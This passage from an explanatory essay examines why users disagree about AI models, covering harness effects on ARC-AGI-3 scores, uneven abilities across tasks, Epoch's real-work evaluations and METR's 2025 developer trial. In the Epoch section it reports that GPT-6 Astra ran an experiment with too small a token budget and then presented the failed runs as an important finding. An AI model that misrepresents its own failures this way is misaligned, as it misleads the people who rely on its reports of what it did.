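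Han and colleagues built that harness in stages. Higher limits on actions and time brought the score to 51.7%. Adding a continuous conversation with compaction raised it to 65.8%, and adding two files of notes raised it to 70.1%. They then stored every past frame and let the model reopen and enlarge any of them, which raised the score to 94.1%. Like the lookup in Lencevicius's experiment, this stage made lost observations recoverable. A tool that reads exact color values brought the final score to 99.0%.

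*NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes another harness, in which the model writes and runs Python and keeps a long-term memory. All of these scores belong to GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 games:

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official: text grids, reasoning discarded, oldest turns deleted | 13.3% |
| OpenAI: text grids, reasoning retained, compaction | 38.3% |
| Official, with images in place of text grids | 47.3% |
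| NVIDIA: Python and long-term memory | 85.1% |
| VISTA: images, notes, stored frames, exact color values | 99.0% |

Someone who quoted any one of these rows as "GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3" would be reporting a real result.

Images can lower a model's accuracy. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) turned text problems into pictures of the same text, and every model tested did worse on the pictures, even when it could copy out the words correctly. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), adding pictures of the puzzles to the text cut the accuracy of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B from about 10% to 2.8%.

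Levental (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, found that even the style of an image affects how well models read it. Levental showed three models images of 15-by-15 grids and asked them to copy out which cells were filled. The filled cells were "#" characters in one version and black squares in the other. Levental scored the models by F1, which combines the share of filled cells a model found with the share of its marks that were right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83% on the characters and 30% on the squares, ChatGPT 5.2 scored 84% and 39%, and Gemini 3 scored 63% and 29%.

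The models Levental tested are several generations old, and the instructions forbade them to use code, which could have read the squares exactly. But the results need not conflict with those of Han and colleagues. Pictures seem to help when a model has to work out how objects are arranged, but to hurt when it needs exact words or positions. Even in VISTA, the tool for reading exact colors added five points. Pasting a spreadsheet as text and sending a screenshot of it give the model different tasks, and users are unlikely to mention which they did when reporting how it went.

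### One model under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its 55 semi-private games, which it uses to test commercial models, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only what the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

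| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort under the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort under the Standard harness. Its best run under the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 under the Standard harness. At maximum effort under the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

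Two users could disagree about whether the effort setting matters and both be right. Going from low to maximum effort more than tripled the score under the Standard harness, but made almost no difference under the Provider Adapter, where the score was already near the top.

Oddly, low reasoning effort did worse than no reasoning under the Standard harness. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does so in private reasoning, which the harness discards. Chance may also have played a part, since ARC Prize's testing policy is to report a single run.

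Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol in a few months. Constantin's headline therefore overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction scored only 38.3% on the public games, so those two settings don't bring every model close to 100%.

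### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

Viewers had made the same kind of mistake in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it promoted the model's progress in the 1996 adventure game Pokémon Red, and David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, publicly streamed Claude playing it. Joel Z, a software engineer with no ties to Google, then began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game. By April, Gemini was almost twice as far along after about a third as many actions, and many viewers concluded that Gemini was the better player.

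The two models had very different help. Claude received a screenshot overlaid with a coordinate grid, and a tool walked the character to any square Claude named. Gemini's screenshots had more detailed text labels, and it also received a text map. Both models were bad at reading the game's graphics, so the labels and map helped Gemini avoid much of what was hardest for Claude.

On 14 April Joel Z also gave Gemini a helper for finding routes, which was another copy of Gemini instructed to work through a standard search method step by step. It got the main model through a maze in the game villains' hideout. The helper could plan a route across any part of a map that Gemini had already visited. Claude's tool reached only to the edge of the screen, so Claude had to work out for itself how to get around a long wall.

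A Google manager who publicized Gemini's progress mentioned that the harnesses differed, and Joel Z, who was still changing Gemini's harness during the run, said the stream did not show that Gemini was better than Claude. But a chart of progress through the game compares the models without showing how their harnesses differed. Each model also had only one run, and luck matters in Pokémon. Gemini once failed a difficult section because its bag was full and it couldn't pick up an item it needed.

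When a hobbyist ran models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in another harness, the differences between them looked fairly small, and without a refined harness all of them struggled even to leave the bedroom where the game begins. Later models got further with less help. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5, in a harness that still gave less assistance than most, had won all eight badges, though after 230,000 steps it was stuck on a boulder puzzle near the end of the game. In July OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only images of the screen. The labels and maps of 2025 had made up for a weakness that newer models mostly don't have. Nobody ran enough games under equal conditions to show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was a better player than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

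### Which harness measures the model

ARC Prize originally wanted everyone to use the same bare interface. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argued that ordinary people solve these games without instructions or tools, so a general intelligence should need no special help either. A common interface also makes models easier to compare and keeps harness builders' skill from affecting the score.

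OpenAI replied that a test always measures a model together with its settings, and that the settings should match real use. It had trained its models to rely on retained reasoning, which its own products provide. The argument may still be right even though OpenAI, having just received a poor score, had an obvious interest in making it.

A minimal harness also affects some models more than others, because deleting private reasoning does more harm to a model that thinks in private than to one that writes its thoughts into its replies. And the harness weakens the comparison with people that Chollet's argument depends on. A human player sees colored shapes and remembers their plan from a minute ago, while a model in the original harness received digits and lost its plans after every move.

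However, "real use" covers more than ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI advised developers to move from its older interface to the one that retains reasoning, and mentioned that generic harnesses had dropped reasoning in other people's earlier tests. Some developers presumably build products that drop it too, and the Standard harness may be a more realistic test of what their customers get.

Chollet partly conceded the point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said that general settings any customer can switch on are fair, provided that testers report them along with the cost. He still rules out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses and treats them as separate measures of how models compare under the same minimal interface and how well a model does with the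 features its maker designed for it.

Another faulty comparison came from The Decoder, which set Sol's 38.3% against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Sol's score was on the public games, but the 30.2% probably came from the semi-private set. Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's published results that Opus 5 had scored 40.7% on the public games in the official harness, slightly ahead of Sol with OpenAI's preferred settings.

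### Removing an obstacle or supplying the solution

Some harnesses let a model use the abilities it already has, and others do part of the task for it. As an extreme example of the second kind, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human players' moves, whatever model is attached to it.

Retained reasoning is at the other end, because it contains nothing about any game and returns to the model only what the model itself has produced. Gemini's route-finder was a mixed case. The game's mazes are meant to make the player find a way through, and a person had told the route-finder which method to use.

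What counts as an obstacle depends on the purpose of the test. In a second trial, Banwait told Gemini 3.1 Pro what each object in a hard level did, and the model cleared the level in six actions. Banwait concluded that its planning had been sound and that faulty perception had caused the earlier failure. But working out what the objects do is much of what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. The second trial shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but not whether it could have discovered them itself.

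Testing a harness on tasks its builders had not seen can show what it contributes. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then ran the harnesses on the full public set. One of them, the Duke harness, appears to have the model write and run Python to analyze the game, judging by ARC Prize (2026)'s description of a similar entry in its competition. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

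The contrast between TR87 and BP35 shows that a harness can work very well on one unfamiliar game and be useless on the next. Neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with, but ARC Prize took the contrast as evidence that success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones, and The Decoder's launch coverage described the 97.1% as a result on a known game. ARC Prize also inferred from the 97.1% that the text format wasn't holding models back. One game was too little evidence for that, and GPT-5.6 Sol's later jump from 13% to 47% with images suggests that the format was a limitation.

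VISTA has passed a broader version of this check. With little adaptation, the same harness improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results on two collections of browser games. It also raised accuracy from 41% to 63% on a set of visual puzzles about mazes and tangled lines. This suggests the harness mostly removes obstacles. Han and colleagues caution that the public ARC-AGI-3 games came out before the models they used, so they may have been in the training data.

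Users build harnesses of their own, often without calling them that. A programmer whose agent keeps failing may add a file of instructions that lists every trap in the codebase, and after a month the agent does excellent work. If the programmer then tells a friend that the model handles large codebases well, the friend will be testing a different system, because the friend has no such file.

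## Abilities that are uneven from task to task

Suppose the programmer sends the friend the file of instructions, so that they use the same system, and both try it hundreds of times. They may still disagree about how good the model is, because the programmer moves old code to new databases and the friend designs screens for a phone app. If the model is excellent with databases and mediocre at design, both will form accurate but conflicting opinions of it.

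*Jaggedness* is the unevenness of a model's abilities across tasks, compared with the human pattern. The word comes from an experiment with management consultants that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published in 2023. Gans (2026) reports in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier". Consultants could not predict from a task's apparent difficulty whether the AI could do it. The models of 2023 are long out of date, but the idea is still in use, and Karpathy later called the same pattern "jagged intelligence".

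### Measuring jaggedness

A group at Google DeepMind has proposed a way to put a number on jaggedness. For each task, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare the model's score with the scores of a group of people:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ (standard deviation of human scores)

A z of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is better than about 84% of people. Models are so far ahead of people at some tasks that a single enormous z would swamp the others, so Morris and colleagues clip each value at a limit, such as 3 and −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped values across all the tasks:

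J = √(average of (z − mean z)²)

J is zero when a model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task, so a model that was equally bad at everything would count as perfectly even.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. The AIME is a 15-question mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is an older set of visual puzzles from the makers of ARC-AGI-3.

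| | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, average (standard deviation) | 6.24 (3.5) | 64.2% (22.8) | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 41%, z = −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25, z = 2.29 | 75%, z = 0.47 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-values. It fell by 0.6 from one Gemini model to the next, which would mean that Gemini's abilities had become more even. Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method, and the fall is weak evidence of a real change.

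Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to full marks on the AIME, so its z-score there could rise by only about 0.5, compared with 2.6 on the puzzles. Almost any large improvement would therefore have lowered J, even if the model's mathematical ability had actually improved faster than its pattern recognition. A model with perfect scores on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, because full marks are 2.5 standard deviations above the human average on one test and 1.6 on the other.

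Morris and colleagues also used different comparison groups for the two tests, experts for mathematics and people in general for the puzzles. Most adults would score close to zero on the AIME. If people in general were the baseline for both tests, the two models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.0 and 1.3.

J also depends on which tasks go into it. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, lists of practical skills, and records of what people use models for. A model could look smooth on one set of tasks and jagged on another. They also suggest comparing the profile tests produce with the one users perceive. If the two differ, users may be failing to get the model's best work, or the tests may leave out much of what users do.

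### Disagreement that lasts

If a model succeeded 70% of the time at every task, two users' success rates after ten tasks each would typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance. The difference would shrink to about 5 points after a hundred tasks each and to less than 2 after a thousand. Disagreements between these users about the model would therefore fade as they used it more.

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of the tasks that half of its users give it and 45% of the tasks from the other half, for an overall average of 70%. If Ana is in the first half and Ben is in the second, the expected gap between their success rates is 50 points, whether they have each tried ten tasks or a thousand. More experience makes their disagreement harder to settle, because each can soon rule out luck as the explanation. After a hundred tasks, chance typically shifts Ana's observed rate by only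 about 2 points and Ben's by about 5.

More generally, let *p* be a user's success probability averaged over that user's own work, and let every user try *n* tasks. Then

variance of users' success rates = (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ *n* + (variance of *p*)

The first term comes from chance and shrinks as people try more tasks. The variance of *p* comes from differences in their work and stays the same however many tasks they try. In this example the formula gives 0.1475 ÷ *n* + 0.0625, so chance contributes more to the spread when each person has tried one or two tasks, and jaggedness contributes more from the third task on.

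When *n* is 1, the total is 0.21, the same as for the even model. A thousand people who each describe one try therefore can't show whether a model is jagged or merely unreliable. Distinguishing the two requires repeated results from the same people, or having people swap tasks. If Ana succeeds on only half of the jobs that Ben gives her, Ben's poor results are due to the jobs. If she succeeds on nine out of ten, the difference is probably due to how Ben works with the model.

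Different jobs can also lead people to rank two models in opposite orders. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and calculates separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. A mathematician and a programmer who had each used both models could honestly recommend different ones. Astra's overall lead is too small to establish which model is better, and Epoch's newsletter of 23 October put Fable 5.1 at 166 as well.

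### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans, an economist, built a mathematical model of how a system can be good on average and still surprise its users with failures on tasks that resemble its successes. In the model, all tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at certain points on the line and estimates the rest by interpolation, which means drawing a straight line between the nearest known answer on each side.

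The true answers wander unpredictably between the known points, so the estimate gets worse with distance from them. For a task at position *x* in a gap that runs from *a* to *b*, the expected squared error is

(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) ÷ (*b* − *a*)

The expected squared error is zero at either end of the gap and greatest in the middle, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. Its average over the whole gap is a sixth of the length. In a gap 8 units long, the expected squared error is about 0.5 for a task half a unit from a known point and 2 for a task in the middle. A user who can't see the known points can't tell which of these tasks is riskier.

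Gans explains the main result with a bridge whose pylons are the known points. Half of its spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers who arrive at random wait longer than half the average interval between buses, since more of them arrive during the long intervals. Someone who considers the bridge safe only when the typical span is under 6 metres will be reassured by the average of 5 but not by walking across it.

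The effect grows as the spans become more uneven. If every span were 5 metres long, the walker's average would also be 5 metres. Gans analyzes in most detail the case where the pylons stand at completely random positions. The walker's average would then be twice the ordinary average, and the expected error would also double.

Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The walker's average falls to 3.4 metres but is still 36% above the ordinary average, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. Gans uses this to illustrate what happens when companies train larger models on more data. Errors shrink everywhere, but some regions stay just as weak relative to the rest, and failures there still surprise people.

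Gans's model is theoretical and isn't based on measurements of real AI systems. The paradox also applies less directly to benchmarks than to the bridge, because an engineer can average the lengths of spans, but a benchmark averages over questions. A benchmark will overstate an AI model's ability only if it takes too many questions from the areas the model covers well. Gans suggests that some do, which is plausible when test-writers and training data draw on the same textbooks and exams. A benchmark made from a fair sample of users' real requests would include questions from the long gaps as often as users ask them.

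### Users who know where the gaps are

Gans arrives at the figure of 6.8 metres by assuming that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. Few people who have used a model for months still spread their tasks evenly. They learn, for example, that it writes good database queries but makes clumsy slides, so they make the slides themselves.

Suppose a walker crosses every short span but turns back at three out of every four long ones. The walker then covers equal distances on long and short spans, so the experienced average falls to 5 metres. If the walker were slightly more cautious, it would fall below the ordinary average. The paradox would then reverse, and the user's experience would be better than the model's overall quality.

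Gans models two kinds of user, who both compare the AI's error with *q*, the largest squared error at which the AI is still worth using. A "blind" user has to make one decision for all tasks and should adopt the AI only if its average error is below *q*. A "calibrated" user can see the expected error on each task and uses the AI whenever that error is below *q*. The calibrated user always gains something, even from an AI too unreliable for the blind user to adopt.

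A veteran's praise for a model can reflect which tasks they give it. Suppose a model succeeds at 95% of the tasks in one half of a job and 45% in the other. A newcomer who hands over everything will see 70% of the tasks succeed, while a veteran who does the second half themselves will see 95% succeed, even if both use the same model and the veteran's prompts are no better. The veteran might say that the model "handles nearly everything I give it", and a newcomer could easily take this to mean the whole job.

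Users can also give a model an unrepresentative mix of tasks without any skill in choosing them. People have written far more about common tasks than about rare ones, so someone with ordinary requests probably asks mostly for things that the training data covers well, while a specialist in an obscure field asks mostly for things it covers thinly. Someone who turns to a model only after failing at a task will give it unusually hard ones.

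People have to learn by trial and error which tasks a model fails at, so nobody judges its reliability perfectly. Gans derives a limit on how fast they can learn this. Learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways, or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks. Both are true of most office work. Experienced users' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who stopped asking models for slides in the spring won't find out that a model released in the autumn makes good ones.

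### Why models are uneven

Gans scatters the known points at random, but the weak areas of real models follow patterns, and researchers have offered several explanations for them.

One possible explanation for this unevenness is training on rewards that software can check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works well for sums or code with tests, where marking is easy and certain, but badly for a eulogy or a marketing plan. Morris and colleagues suggest that such training may make abilities more uneven because it pushes the model toward specific goals, although they present no measurements.

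Companies also put more work into the abilities that customers will pay for. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says AI development has focused on areas including code and video creation. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, give a mathematical version of this argument. They treat training as a limited amount of change to the network, divided among abilities in shares that add up to one. A larger share for coding leaves less for everything else, except that training one ability improves others that rely on the same underlying skill. Much of this conclusion follows from how they define the shares, and they report no experiments.

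The effect of checkable rewards is hard to separate from that of commercial priorities, because code is both easy to check and lucrative. Other fields have only one of these features. Competition mathematics is easy to check, but few customers buy it. Graphic design is a large business, but software can't reliably tell a good poster from a bad one. Frontier models are much stronger at mathematics than at design, which suggests that checkability matters more. But AI companies also value mathematics for its prestige and as preparation for other kinds of reasoning, so this comparison doesn't fully separate checkability from company priorities.

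A third possibility is that a model learns only part of an intermediate skill because its training rewards only the final result. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) tested this idea with very small networks and an artificial game. In each round, four records put weights into five slots, and the total in slot 1 makes the round low, neutral or high. A high round turns a hidden switch on, a low round turns it off, and a neutral round leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict the chances for the next round, which are 50% low, 25% neutral and 25% high when the switch is off. When the switch is on, the chances of low and high are swapped. To predict well, the network has to work out the total in slot 1, at least roughly, but the training never rewarded it for adding.

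Tsiokos then trained a simple classifier to read the totals from the network's internal state. It recovered the total in slot 1 up to 98% of the time, but the totals in the other slots only 5% to 10% of the time. The network had learned the part of the arithmetic its task required. When the network mistook one kind of round for another, the total was usually close to a cutoff, such as the one between neutral and high.

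The network's average error was less than a thirtieth of the study's pass mark. But on some specially constructed sequences, its predictions were off by about the difference between the two sets of chances, as if it had the switch in the wrong position. Most people who used such a network would call it nearly perfect, but someone whose work involved totals near the cutoffs would see many of its mistakes.

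When Tsiokos fed a learned version of the totals directly into the prediction, the number of misread rounds fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 17, but some failures remained even with perfect totals. A network that could already add perfectly began making errors in its sums after a single update of further training on prediction alone.

Tsiokos notes that the unlearned arithmetic explains only part of the failures and that the result still needs testing in larger systems. These networks had a few dozen internal units, so the study shows that the mechanism can occur but does not yet show how much of the unevenness of frontier models it explains. The mechanism is compatible with the other explanations, since checkable rewards and commercial priorities influence which final results training rewards.

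### High on an index, below standard at work

Epoch AI has tested how well benchmark scores predict models' performance on its own staff's work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders applied the standards Epoch uses for its employees, written out as a list of requirements for each task. A model's score was the share of requirements its work met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task to the model.

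Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. One would expect this pattern if checkable rewards cause much of the unevenness.

The unevenness also appeared within single tasks. The models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to follow, but its chart was so crowded that it communicated little, while the one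 Epoch's designer had made was clean and simple.

Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% is still a failed task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. One weak step can spoil an otherwise excellent job. A user who needs only research ideas will therefore report success with the same system that fails a user who needs a finished experiment.

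Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard that Epoch applies to its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index, so leading on benchmarks did not make a model good enough to take over the work.

With so few tasks, a different selection could have changed the scores considerably, and the graders' taste must have affected some of the marks. A research group that publishes charts and articles also isn't a typical employer. Other tests of practical work use a different mix of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, but called it bad at software engineering. They chose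 the fields where they expect frontier models to have the most impact and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. So a software company could have good reason to reject the model at the top of their ranking.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, offers a possible reason why GPT-6.2 Astra can lead a benchmark and still disappoint its users. He thinks the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This weakness would have little effect on benchmark scores because benchmark questions, unlike most requests from colleagues, usually spell out what counts as an answer. Mowshowitz bases his view on his own impressions and on users' comments, which were mostly negative, so the hypothesis still needs a direct test.

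### People are uneven too

Morris and colleagues accept that no person is equally good at everything, so their jaggedness index uses groups of people as the baseline. It measures only how far a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses departs from the human one. If most people find long division harder than naming colors, a model with the same pattern counts as smooth.

That departure matters because people rely on the human pattern when they judge others. Someone who hears an accountant explain an obscure tax rule will assume that the accountant can add up a column of figures, and will almost always be right. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. Users apply the human pattern to a model when they see it solve a hard problem and infer that it can manage an easier one, or see it fail at something trivial and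 conclude that it can't be trusted with anything serious. Their observations are accurate, but their conclusions are opposite and equally unjustified.

However, the essay overstates the difference. Its examples include a 2025 finding by Apple researchers that adding an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as the size of some of the kiwis to be counted, often made models fail them. Those models are now old. AI skills do predict one another to some extent. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on others, and a single index of capability would be meaningless without that correlation.

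Epoch's figures give a rough idea of how much unevenness remains. GPT-6 Astra's overall score was 4 points above that of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, while Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering were 6 points apart. If the scales are comparable, Astra's scores in these two technical fields differed by more than the overall scores of the two model generations.

### Whether progress is smoothing the profile

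Models have lost many of the weaknesses that once made them look absurd. Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, writes that jaggedness, or unevenness in ability, in Claude Fable 5.2 "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". From a single prompt, the model worked out how to control a tiny keyboard with light-up keys and wrote six games for it. Mollick could find no public instructions for controlling the keyboard. The model also produced a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had written it.

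He found that the remaining weaknesses were in taste and judgment. When he asked Fable to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

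Users' disagreements depend on absolute differences in success rates. Progress can smooth the profile in this absolute sense even if, as in Gans's theory, adding pylons leaves the relative unevenness of the bridge unchanged. Suppose a better model halves every failure rate, so that Ana's falls from 5% to 2.5% and Ben's from 55% to 27.5%. Ben still sees eleven times as many failures as Ana, so the model is as jagged as before in Gans's sense, but the gap between their success rates shrinks from 50 points to 25.

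Practitioners will agree more only if they keep doing the same tasks, but people, including testers, tend to give a better model harder work. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. The remaining tasks were the ones that models still failed. A test that leaves out whatever models have mastered will keep showing weaknesses however even their abilities become, so Epoch's results can't show that abilities are still as uneven as they were.

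As models' faults shift from plain errors to poor judgment, disagreements about them also become harder to resolve. Two people can check a sum and agree that it is wrong, but they may not agree that a website is dull. Mollick found it hard to say whether the fault lay in the model, his instructions or a difference of taste.

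## What users believe and what measurements find

Many anecdotes are about how much a model helped, as in "It saved me half a day." Such claims depend on a guess, even though time can be measured and so should be easier to agree on than taste. Users can time the work they did with the model, but they have to estimate how long it would have taken without it.

People can misjudge how AI tools affect their work. In early 2025, a group of experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had actually slowed them down.

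### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

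Each developer listed work that their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, split into tasks of up to two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The finished code went through the project's normal review, and the developers reported how long they had worked, including any time spent on corrections.

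The developers listed the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't pick the easy ones for AI. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

| | Change in working time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
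| Measured | +19% |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes by hand therefore took about 119 minutes with AI. The developers knew roughly how long their tasks had taken. On tasks with both self-reported times and screen recordings, the reported times implied a slowdown of 24% and the recordings implied 25%. But the developers misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI. If AI had cut the time by 20%, as they believed, the 119-minute job would have taken almost 150 minutes by hand.

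The slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A simple comparison of average times gives 34%, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty. The developers' belief that they had saved 20% of their time lies far outside the interval. METR considered the misjudgment better supported than the slowdown, and more likely to hold in other settings.

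Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers overestimated AI and so may have used it too much. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left little for a model to add. The projects were large and complex, and much of what someone needed to know to change them safely wasn't written down. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before undoing everything and solving it by hand. But another developer, using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours.

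One participant, the only active maintainer of a program with about a million lines of code, worked through 19 tasks on weekends. One task that should have taken half an hour took more than four hours with AI. The agents got stuck on trivial formatting errors and wrote tests that ignored the project's conventions. Getting them to produce repetitive tests felt like a game and was more engaging than typing the tests out, but after rereading the notes, the developer didn't think it had been faster. The developer also wasn't sure whether the four-hour task would have taken even longer without AI.

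The trial is now out of date because models' time horizons have grown so much since then. Even in 2025, Becker and colleagues cautioned that their results did not rule out large time savings on new, small or unfamiliar projects.

### How a sincere user gets it wrong

A user who wants to know whether AI saves time has to add up everything it costs. Suppose prompting and waiting take 10 minutes, checking the result takes 15, and half of the results need an hour of repair. The average time is

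10 + 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 55 minutes

An engineer who could do the job by hand in 45 minutes loses 10 minutes on average by using the tool. But half the attempts take only 25 minutes, and those are easy to remember as the times the tool worked. If the engineer thinks of the repairs as ordinary debugging, the tool seems to cut the time by almost half.

People may also overlook time spent waiting, because they aren't doing anything difficult. One developer in the trial read Twitter while the agent worked. In the recordings that METR's staff labeled, developers spent about 4% of their time on AI tasks waiting for output and 9% reviewing and cleaning it up. In a 119-minute job, these add up to about 15 minutes. Even if the developers had forgotten all of it, they would still have remembered about 104 minutes of work, so forgetting can't fully explain why they thought AI had helped. They must also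 have overestimated how long the work would have taken without AI, or answered a different question from the one they were asked.

That question may have been whether the work felt easier. Some of the developers found that working with AI took less effort, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after the trial. People can like a tool for reasons other than speed. In a survey of 2,898 engineers, *Beyond the Commit* (2026) found that 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, although about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 engineers who saved only 30 minutes a week were very satisfied, and over 100 who saved more than two hours a week were neutral or dissatisfied.

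Keeping a log wouldn't solve the problem for most people. Suppose the lengths of someone's tasks typically vary by a factor of two, and they compare eight tasks done with AI to eight done without. Chance alone will typically make one group's tasks look about 40% longer than the other's. They would need about 250 tasks to distinguish a 19% difference from chance, roughly as many as all 16 developers completed together.

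Users don't always overestimate how much AI helps them, so readers can't correct their estimates by subtracting a fixed amount. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of Copilot, in which everyone wrote the same simple web server. Participants who had Copilot were 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The task was short and well defined, with no existing codebase for Copilot to get wrong.

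### Why METR distrusts its second experiment

Small improvements in reliability can turn a loss of time into a gain. If only one result in five needs repair, the engineer's average falls from 55 minutes to 37, less than the 45 minutes the task takes by hand. METR started a new experiment in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had made such a difference.

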